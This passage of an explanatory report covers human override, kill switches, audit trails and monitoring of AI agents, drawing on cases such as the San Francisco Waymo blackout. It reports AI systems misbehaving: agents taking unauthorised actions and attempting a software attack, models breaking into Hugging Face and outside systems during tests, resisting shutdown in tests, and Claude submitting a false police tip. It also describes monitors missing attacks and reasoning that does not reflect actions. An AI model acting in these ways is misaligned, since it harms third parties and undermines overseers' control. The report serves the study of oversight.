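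National rules have taken longer. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes an urgent alert in May 2026 that required grid companies to take seven actions, because these losses happen in seconds and leave little or no time to respond. FERC, the federal energy regulator, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) on 16 July, giving NERC until the end of the year to file its first mandatory standards for computing sites. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reported in October that the version that passed NERC's final ballot covers sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. PJM said in August that this first set would not include minimum ride-through requirements, which it expected in 2027.

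Without waiting for them, PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own ride-through rules, to take effect on 16 January 2027, two and a half years after the first large loss in Virginia. PJM (2026) says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. Unlike Texas, PJM would apply the rules to existing sites, which would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites, so exempting them would leave the equipment behind the July event largely unchanged.

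## Human override

In 2024, equipment in Virginia's data centres disconnected them from the grid automatically, but many stayed on backup power until someone reconnected them by hand. Most automated systems leave some decisions to people in a similar way. A person may approve each action before it happens, supervise a running system and step in when something looks wrong, or shut the system down in an emergency. For the purchasing agent, the three jobs would look like this:

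| | What the person must see | How long they have | What the command does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The exact order, including the supplier, amount and bank account | Until the company needs the goods, because the agent waits | Allows or refuses one order |
| Supervision | Current spending, unusual patterns and warnings | From the warning until the next harmful payment | Pauses, corrects or takes over one task while other work continues |
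| Emergency shutdown | Signs of a serious fault, and what depends on the agent | Often seconds or minutes | Stops all the agent's work and cuts off its access |

Approval gives a person the most control over a single action, but only if the request contains the right details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level instruction. For example, a manager who approves "restock ventilator parts" has not checked which bank account the agent will pay. The request also has to come before the agent does anything irreversible. The paper calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control".

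Supervisors are freed from routine decisions but must still notice unusual ones. Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in four other countries warns that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Someone supervising 20 agents, each taking 30 actions a minute, would have to follow ten actions a second. In practice, that person watches a summary and alarms, and depends on whoever decided what should trigger the alarms.

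Emergency shutdown requires the least understanding of the fault. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected the router without finding the forgotten code. The person with the switch still needs to know what else it will stop, and needs the authority to use it without calling a meeting first.

### What a stop command leaves running

Suppose a fraudster has tricked the purchasing agent into paying a fake supplier. The agent has issued 20 payments of €10,000, each too small to need approval, when the finance director notices and stops it. Six have already gone out as instant transfers, which arrive within seconds. Another ten are with the bank for payment tomorrow, and four are waiting in the company's own payment software. Stopping the agent prevents new payments but doesn't cancel the fourteen still pending, so another €140,000 will leave the company unless someone cancels them separately.

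The director therefore needs a way to cancel instructions the agent has already issued as well as block new ones. Staff can delete the four payments in the company's queue. They can also cancel the ten at the bank if they act today, because EU payment rules generally let a customer withdraw a future-dated payment until the end of the business day before it is due. They should also revoke the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to the payment service. Otherwise a second copy of the agent, or a task it scheduled last week, could keep making payments.

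After revoking the agent's access, the company can roll back its list of approved suppliers to the version from before the fraud. If it rolls back the list first, the agent may add the fake supplier again. Rollback does not recover the €60,000 that has already gone. The company has to ask the recipient's bank to return the money, and the bank may find the account empty.

While an automatic purchasing system is stopped, genuine suppliers still expect payment and a hospital still needs its parts. A fallback might be a clerk with a list of critical suppliers and permission to pay them by hand. Staff should practise this occasionally, because after two years of automatic purchasing, the people who knew how to do it may have left.

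### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project. The attempt failed, and researchers found no evidence of real-world harm. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said of such incidents that relying only on detection after the event would not be enough.

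The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that this may take more than stopping the AI process. The organisation should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its connection to the underlying model. Many agents run on a company's own computers but call a language model on someone else's servers to choose each step. Cutting that connection stops such an agent from choosing its next step, but it would not recall the ten payments at the bank.

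Several of the NCSC's other recommendations make a shutdown easier. If each agent has its own identity, staff can block one agent without locking out everybody who shares its account. The NCSC also recommends that named people be responsible for what each agent does, and that someone monitor high-risk agents in real time. It says organisations might run agents only during office hours at first, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible, because fewer staff may be available to carry out a shutdown at night. The advice is not binding, and the NCSC expects formal guidance to replace it.

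Companies are already building kill switches for AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning as they work and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing when in doubt is a good default, but whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on how quickly harm could occur. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Knight, by contrast,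 would have lost about $300 million during a 30-minute review.

A shutdown also depends on a person or program detecting the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks went undetected in every trial, and the monitoring caught only eight of them every time. AI models have also sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so the switch should work without the model's cooperation.

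### The San Francisco blackout

A blackout in San Francisco shows what can happen when hundreds of machines need human help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out its traffic lights. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis on the streets, and their driving system used AI.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of the service, and they had worked during smaller outages. On 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for confirmation.

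*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, describes the consequences, repeating figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. The city took the other 4% to mean up to 64 retrievals, and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported at least 63.

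The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a stoppage of three minutes and one of 40 minutes count the same, and Waymo has kept the durations confidential over the city's objections. SFMTA's filing gives some idea of what the longer ones involved:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in.
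- Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. the city told robotaxi companies to avoid the area around another fire. A Waymo car then blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

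Dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., while the city's emergency line was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day. One call to the hotline lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

People standing next to a car had only limited power to override it. Firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car, they may release control so a firefighter can move it. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The ordinary and emergency ways of getting a car moving therefore failed from a common cause, as paired safety channels do when a flood or a bad setting affects both.

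Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in waves. Yet the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips, but cars already on the road still had to get out of the way, much as the payments at the bank remained after the agent had stopped. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

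SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. It also thinks its count is too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and did not report everything.

In an earlier, smaller incident, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. After the December blackout, Waymo updated its software to give the cars more information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It has since told the city that it has given its hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

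### How the backlog grows

A simple queue shows why the delays could become so long. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Suppose a fleet normally sends 600 requests an hour and its remote staff can answer 1,200. They are idle half the time, so the operation looks well staffed. A blackout then raises the rate to 2,400 an hour. After t hours, the number of cars waiting is

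(2,400 − 1,200) × t

which comes to 600 after 30 minutes. The staff need another 30 minutes to answer 600 requests, so a car that joins the queue at that point waits half an hour. Even if the rate then drops straight back to 600 an hour, clearing the backlog takes a further hour. A surge that lasted 30 minutes has caused 90 minutes of delays.

The company could double its staff, but on a normal day three-quarters of their time would go unused. Halving the number of requests would prevent the backlog just as well. Waymo's software update reduces requests by letting cars cross more dark junctions without a person's confirmation. That may well be safer overall, since the cars are supposed to handle these junctions anyway, but Waymo had to reduce human oversight to keep the service working.

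Answering urgent requests first would also help. If one request in 50 came from a car blocking an emergency vehicle, there would be only 48 of these an hour, which the staff could easily handle. But the staff would need to know which requests were urgent, and in San Francisco the people who could have told them were waiting on hold.

Before Waymo explained the delays, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one car might first require moving another. The simple queue leaves this out. If stopped cars trap others, which then also request help, the backlog grows faster and faster.

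Smith also questions how the industry classifies such cars. At level 4 of the standard scale of driving automation, a car must be able to reach a safe condition without a person's help. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for assistance, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

### Whether people notice the errors

More staff would have shortened Waymo's queue, but people can still approve mistakes when they have plenty of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have followed bad advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag.

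*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

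In a more recent experiment on how people oversee an agent, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their bodies responded, and asked how confident they were.

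Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, while others had evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. The same team had heard how this happens in earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users. One said it was easy to stop checking once the AI was doing a good job. Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

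This is a problem for a company that judges oversight by how often its staff click "approve" or how sure they feel. However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies that reported no automation bias, compared with nine that did. Five of those nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task or special knowledge of it. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real work, which included all four that found no bias.

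A purchasing manager who has to explain a bad payment to the finance director may therefore do better than these experiments suggest, though the radiologists' results are a reason not to count on it. There is also little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

If people catch visible failures and miss silent ones, the obvious remedy is to make more failures visible. A request for approval could show that the supplier changed its bank account yesterday, or that the price is twice last month's, instead of only an amount and a button. The company could also plant errors to see how many its reviewers catch. If it slips 50 bad orders into the queue each month and the reviewers reject 30, they catch about 60% of that kind of error. Someone still has to recognise when to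 intervene, even if a law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, or a shutdown switch, as several bills would.

### Deciding the limits in advance

Researchers disagree about how to respond to the limits of human attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents need closer supervision while they run, because reviewing outputs misses too many errors and no test before release can cover everything an agent might do. These criticisms are fair, but closer supervision requires a great deal of the kind of attention that people find hardest to sustain.

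*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people make more decisions beforehand. Its main example is an agent that manages a research leader's email and diary. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash with an earlier booking. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most refusals fall on them, and the leader ends up neglecting the people she most wants to help.

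Under the paper's proposal, the leader writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider and when it must hand a decision back to her. Conditions for handing back a decision might include high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a gradual drift across many actions. She still intervenes in real time, but at points she has chosen in advance. In the payment fraud, a rule could have paused the agent before it sent a new supplier more than €30,000 in a week. The agent would have stopped at the fourth payment, and the company would have lost at most €30,000, even if nobody had been watching.

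Waymo's experience is the best argument against relying on this approach. Its confirmation checks were also a rule set in advance, and they contributed to the delays once the fleet had grown. The paper does expect people to revise such rules, and the trouble on the hotline in June 2025 gave Waymo a good reason to do so.

Waymo might have done better with a trigger based on the whole fleet's requests instead of one car's uncertainty. For example, once the expected wait exceeds five minutes, the company could stop sending cars into the area and have those nearby park away from traffic. In the illustrative queue, this trigger would take effect after five minutes, with 100 cars waiting instead of 600.

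According to the paper, a company should postpone using a high-risk agent if it cannot make the agent follow its instructions in a form that people can inspect and revise.

### Attackers and insiders

An override that can stop a whole service is also attractive to anyone who wants to disrupt it. In August 2023, someone stopped about 20 trains in north-western Poland by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal, a sequence of three audio tones. The system involved no AI. It could not check who had sent the signal, so anyone with a suitable radio transmitter could use it.

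Attackers can also take over an operator's controls. When hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015, they used the companies' own control systems to disconnect substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. This manual fallback, which did not depend on the computers, proved more useful than the computerised override.

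Insiders can cause a different problem by refusing to give up control. In 2008 a network engineer for the city of San Francisco was the only person with the passwords to much of its network, and withheld them for 12 days. The network kept running, but nobody else could have changed it or repaired a serious fault.

The Polish signal needed authentication, a way to check that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. Authentication does not help against an insider or a thief with a stolen password. Two-person authorisation guards against both by requiring a second person to confirm the command separately. It may also catch honest mistakes. At Knight, a second person might have asked why the team was removing the new code from the seven servers that worked.

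The drawback is delay. Suppose each member of staff has a 90% chance of responding within five minutes, independently of the others:

| Who must respond | Chance of a response within five minutes |
|---|---|
| One named person | 90% |
| Two named people | 81% |
| Any two of five people | 99.95% |
| Any one of five people | 99.999% |

A larger pool removes most of the delay, but it also gives an attacker more accounts to steal. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a blackout could make all five unreachable if they rely on the same phone network.

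Where stopping is safe, it seems best to let any one authorised person pause the system and require two to restart it or raise its limits. Someone acting maliciously could then cause a delay but would need an accomplice to restart the system. Where stopping is dangerous, as with a hospital's supplies or a city's water, one person might be allowed to pause the system for 15 minutes, and the fallback service would start automatically. A longer pause would need a second person's agreement.

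Limiting how much any one switch controls also helps. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. Such chips could stop a dangerous system that had spread across many computers, which unplugging a single machine could not do. But whoever issues the authorisations, or steals the means to issue them, could also switch off every customer that depends on those chips. A separate switch for each agent or district limits the damage from both theft and mistakes. The record of who used each switch should be kept where none of those people can alter it.

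## Audit trails

The record of who used an override switch is one part of an audit trail. The rest must let someone who was not there work out what the system did and why. Suppose a fraudster, posing as a supplier, emails a hospital's purchasing agent and asks it to use a new bank account, and the agent then pays €10,000 into that account. For an investigator to reconstruct the payment, its record should contain something like this:

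| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:05:07.312 UTC |
| Identity | Purchasing agent 7, acting for the supplies manager |
| Model and configuration | Exact model version, prompt version 12, payment policy version 31 |
| Inputs | Invoice 4471 and the supplier's bank details as the agent read them |
| Permission used | Payment key with a limit of €50,000 per order |
| Action | Pay €10,000 to the account ending 302 |
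| Result | The payment company accepted the instruction |
| Human intervention | None |
| Cause | Entry 90,412, in which the agent changed the supplier's bank details |

The link to the payment's cause matters most here because the payment looks normal by itself. Entry 90,412 would link in turn to the fraudster's email. The entry needs more than the model's name, because a developer may update a model without renaming it, and the same model can behave differently with another prompt. Writing "none" under human intervention also helps, since a blank could mean either that nobody intervened or that nobody recorded the intervention.

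The software should record each request before sending it and the result afterwards. If it recorded both at the end, a crash after sending could leave a payment with no record. It should also log requests that a check blocked, since these may be the first sign of an attack.

### One payment in three companies' logs

The hospital sends its payment to a payment company, which passes it to a bank. All three keep their own logs with their own numbering, so the same payment might be order 5512 at the hospital, instruction 1907 at the payment company and transfer 663002 at the bank. If the agent paid the fraudster €10,000 several times that afternoon, the amounts and times may not be enough to match each order with the right transfer.

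A shared identifier solves this. The hospital's software creates a long random number when the email arrives and attaches it to every message that results. Each company records the number beside its own reference, so an investigator can search all three logs for it. Similarly, SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, has since 2018 required payments to carry a unique reference that each bank must pass on unchanged.

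The audit trail breaks at the first company that drops the identifier. Later records still exist, but nothing connects them to the email. This often happens when agents use ordinary websites, because web forms rarely have a field for an identifier.

### When clocks disagree

Without such a link, investigators have to put events in order by their recorded times, and no two clocks agree exactly. Suppose trading firm A's log records a sale at exactly 10:00:00 and firm B's log records another 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. If each clock may be 100 microseconds fast or slow, A's sale could have come 350 microseconds before B's or 50 microseconds after it. The logs establish the order only if

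gap between the recorded times > possible error of clock A + possible error of clock B

so these two firms cannot order events less than 200 microseconds apart.

RTS 25, a technical standard adopted under the EU's MiFID II, limited clock error to 100 microseconds for high-frequency traders, one millisecond for other algorithmic traders and one second for people trading by voice. American rules also hold stock exchanges to 100 microseconds, but they allow brokers 50 milliseconds for electronic orders. An investigator comparing two brokers' logs may therefore be unable to tell which of two events came first, even if they were almost 100 milliseconds apart. A program sending 1,000 orders a second could send about 100 in that time. Clocks with this much error would also be inadequate for a power grid. The voltage dips in Virginia in 2024 lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds each, so an investigator might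 be unable to tell whether a data centre disconnected before or after a dip began.

Message records can also establish the order of events. The bank cannot receive an instruction before the payment company sends it, so a record of receiving that instruction proves that the sending came first, even if the timestamps show the reverse. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described this reasoning in 1978. It cannot establish the order of actions by two traders who never exchanged a message, so markets still need accurate clocks.

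### Detecting changes to a log

Someone responsible for a loss may want to change the record of it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it, as in this example with invented, shortened codes:

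| Entry | Contents | What the software hashes | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent pays €10,000 to account 302 | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager pauses the agent | Entry 2 and 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | Manager restarts the agent | Entry 3 and b409 | e52d |

If the manager later changes €10,000 to €1,000, the hash of entry 1 will no longer be 7c1e. Updating that hash changes the hash of entry 2, which changes the hash of entry 3. A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate all three, so the company has to deposit the latest hash, e52d, with someone independent, such as an outside auditor. The altered chain will then end in a different hash from the one the auditor holds. Entries made since the last deposit can still be changed without detection, so a company that deposits a hash once an hour leaves up to an hour of records unprotected.

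To check one entry against the deposited hash, an auditor has to recalculate every later hash in the chain, which is slow if the log has a billion entries. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. With four entries A, B, C and D, an auditor who holds the root and wants to check C needs only the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, proving that one entry belongs to a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The auditor does not have to see any of the other entries, which may be confidential.

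The VeritasChain Standards Organization, which promotes a framework for applying these methods to AI, says that people affected by an AI decision need "mathematical proof" and not just logs they have to trust. But the mathematics proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the company deposited the hash. If faulty software recorded €10,000 when it paid €40,000, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. Nor can it show that the log is complete, because a payment that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Comparing the hospital's log with the bank's could reveal both problems, unless the same fault or the same dishonest person affected both logs.

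### Flight recorders, car recorders and AI logs

A log also has to survive the failure it describes. An airliner's flight data recorder stores at least 25 hours of measurements in a case built to withstand a crash and fire. American rules list 88 kinds of measurement for most modern airliners, including airspeed and the positions of the controls.

Even flight recorders have lost important evidence. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event because it kept only the last two hours of sound. That December, the recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before the aircraft crashed in South Korea, killing 179 people. An AI system's log can also stop when the system fails if both rely on the same power supply or cloud account.

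Recorders for automated driving can hold much less. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or has a severe failure. These entries usually show whether the driver or the car was in control. In the Cruise crash, a recorder like this could have shown that the car began a manoeuvre to reach a safe stop, but not that it had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

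An AI agent's log can hold far more than a flight recorder, including every document the agent read, but nobody has settled what it should contain. One company might log a whole task as a single event and another might log each step, whereas airspeed means the same thing in every aircraft. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a common approach in ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. A European draft standard, EN 18229-1, refers to it. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft covers how to choose which events to log and what the logs must provide for monitoring a system once it is on the market.

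*Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 5 June 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was at the earlier enquiry stage, so neither was finished. A catalogue entry lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the ISO/IEC standard. Both drafts tie logging to risk management, so companies that assess their risks differently may still log different events.

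### Whether written reasoning is good evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A log can keep this text, but it may not show why the agent acted, because the reasoning may have had no influence on the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the model used the second route, the reasoning can look convincing even though it played no part in the answer.

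In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints to the prompts. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Earlier tests that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three methods of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

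In a simpler keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A log that keeps only the final answers would therefore lose much of the evidence. But longer reasoning is not necessarily better evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

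Reasoning is more informative when the agent needs it to do the task. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small models a filing task with a rule against moving or deleting locked files. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had changed without giving its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted without writing any reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files broke the rule. When it reasoned first, the rate was at most 2.3%. The researchers then replaced its reasoning with text written for a history in which one lock was different. The model acted on the new text even though its own history contradicted it, which shows that the reasoning influenced the action.

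The reasoning can also be wrong and still explain what happened. In 21 of 75 cases in one test, Qwen3-8B moved a file that had just become locked, and each time it had written that the file was unlocked. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the influence of written reasoning to task difficulty. Paying an invoice is an easy task, so an investigator should probably treat the purchasing agent's reasoning as a lead to check. If the agent wrote that the supplier had confirmed the new account by phone, the log should contain a record of that call.

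### Running the agent again

Changing one step and running the agent again is a stronger test of what caused a failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) treats such a rerun as necessary before blaming a failure on something earlier in the agent's history. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used reruns to score diagnoses of 62 failed tasks in a simulated online shop. An AI model read the complete record of each failure, chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the simulation to that moment and let the original agent continue, five times with the new action and five times with the old one.

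Grok 4.7, the highest scorer of 13 models, proposed actions that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the original actions. The differences between models were too small to establish a ranking, and there were five failures that no model repaired. Every model was told that the task had failed and was given the complete record, so good logs do not guarantee a correct diagnosis. However, the test allowed only one corrected action, and some failures may have needed two.

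Reruns can also keep investigators from blaming the last step by default. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step scores between 67% and 96% on older tests, which compare each diagnosis with a label instead of trying it out. In their own test, forcing a strong model to correct the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

The method needs an exact copy of the situation, which is easy to make in a simulation but not for a bank or a city's traffic. A company can come closer by saving the agent's inputs and configuration and using them to rebuild the situation on a test system. It may still be unable to run the same model if the developer has withdrawn it.

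### Storage and privacy

Text records are cheap to store. Those in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps and 14,347 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 57 kilobytes. A company whose agents carried out a million such tasks a day would produce about 21 terabytes of records a year, which would cost about $5,000 to store for a year at around 2 cents per gigabyte a month. An agent usually rereads its whole history at each step, so a log that saves everything the model reads each time, instead of saving each new piece once, could be more than 30 times as large and cost proportionally more.

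Video is a bigger problem. If ten cameras on a driverless car produce 20 gigabytes an hour, 1,000 cars running 15 hours a day produce 300 terabytes a day, over 5,000 times as much as the text logs. A company can delete most of the footage quickly and keep only the minutes around a collision or an alarm. That works for sudden failures but not for slow ones like the biased lending model's, where the evidence was spread over two months of ordinary decisions. It would help to keep a random sample of normal operation too.

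Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. The hospital's log might contain patients' names, private emails and a record of every decision its staff made. Data protection law may require the hospital to erase someone's details, which is difficult if any change to the log breaks the chain of hashes. One solution is to encrypt each person's details with a separate key and hash only the encrypted version. Deleting the key makes the details unreadable, and the hashes still match, but this fails if a copy of the key survives.

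Replacing a phone number with its hash gives weak protection, because a computer can hash every possible number until it finds a match. Passwords and access keys should stay out of the logs, since anyone who reads the logs could use them. The risk also depends on who may read the logs and how long the law requires the company to keep them.

### A false tip that went unnoticed

Even a complete, unaltered log is no help until a person or program checks it. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The tip said the sender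 remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic thought, based on the transcript, that Claude was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, so it did little harm. But Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

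The police and Anthropic had both held a record of the tip since July. The police found theirs after Anthropic contacted them, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The form did not require a name, so the police had no easy way to tell that an AI agent had filled it in. Anthropic's transcript was good enough to reconstruct the model's instructions and exact words, but for more than two months nobody had noticed it among the others.

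The same thing had happened with more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April but did not begin the review that found them until 23 July.

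People cannot read all these records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one later review. Reading those transcripts at one minute each would have taken about 4,000 people a year of full-time work. Programs have to do most of the monitoring, but even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 100,000 would have left staff with about 4,800 false alarms to read in that review.

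Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that search stored transcripts, and a separate real-time program. When that program detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October disclosures, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls were reliable. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new measures blocked every disclosed case when the company tested them. This is a fairly weak test, since Anthropic already knew about those cases when it developed the measures.

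Testing monitors only on old records could also be misleading. In a second part of their study, Canale and Soulis had five models monitor 87 recorded runs step by step, without being told which would fail. Before each irreversible action, the model could let the run continue or replace the action, with only one replacement allowed per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst of the five at preventing them. A company that chose a monitor for how well it explained past failures might therefore get one that is poor at preventing new ones.

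## Who may access data and controls

A power company that uses an AI agent to schedule repairs on its network has to decide which data and equipment the agent may reach, and what operators, auditors, accident investigators, regulators and the public may see of the agent's work. It needs to make these decisions separately. An auditor may need to read every log but has no reason to change anything. The agent needs to book repair crews, which doesn't require reading a customer's medical details.

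### What the agent may read and change

The company might give the agent these permissions:

| Data or control | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and fault reports | All | Nothing |
| Repair schedule | All | Jobs in the next 14 days |
| Crews and spare parts | Availability and skills, but not home addresses | Bookings |
| Customers who depend on medical equipment | Which lines serve them, but not who they are | Nothing |
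| Switches that disconnect a line | Whether each is open or closed | Nothing, but it may ask the control room to act |
| Its own permissions and logs | Its permissions | Nothing |

These access rules follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The row on switches matters most because a wrongly opened switch can black out a district, and one closed at the wrong moment can kill the people working on the line, whereas a wrongly booked crew wastes a morning.

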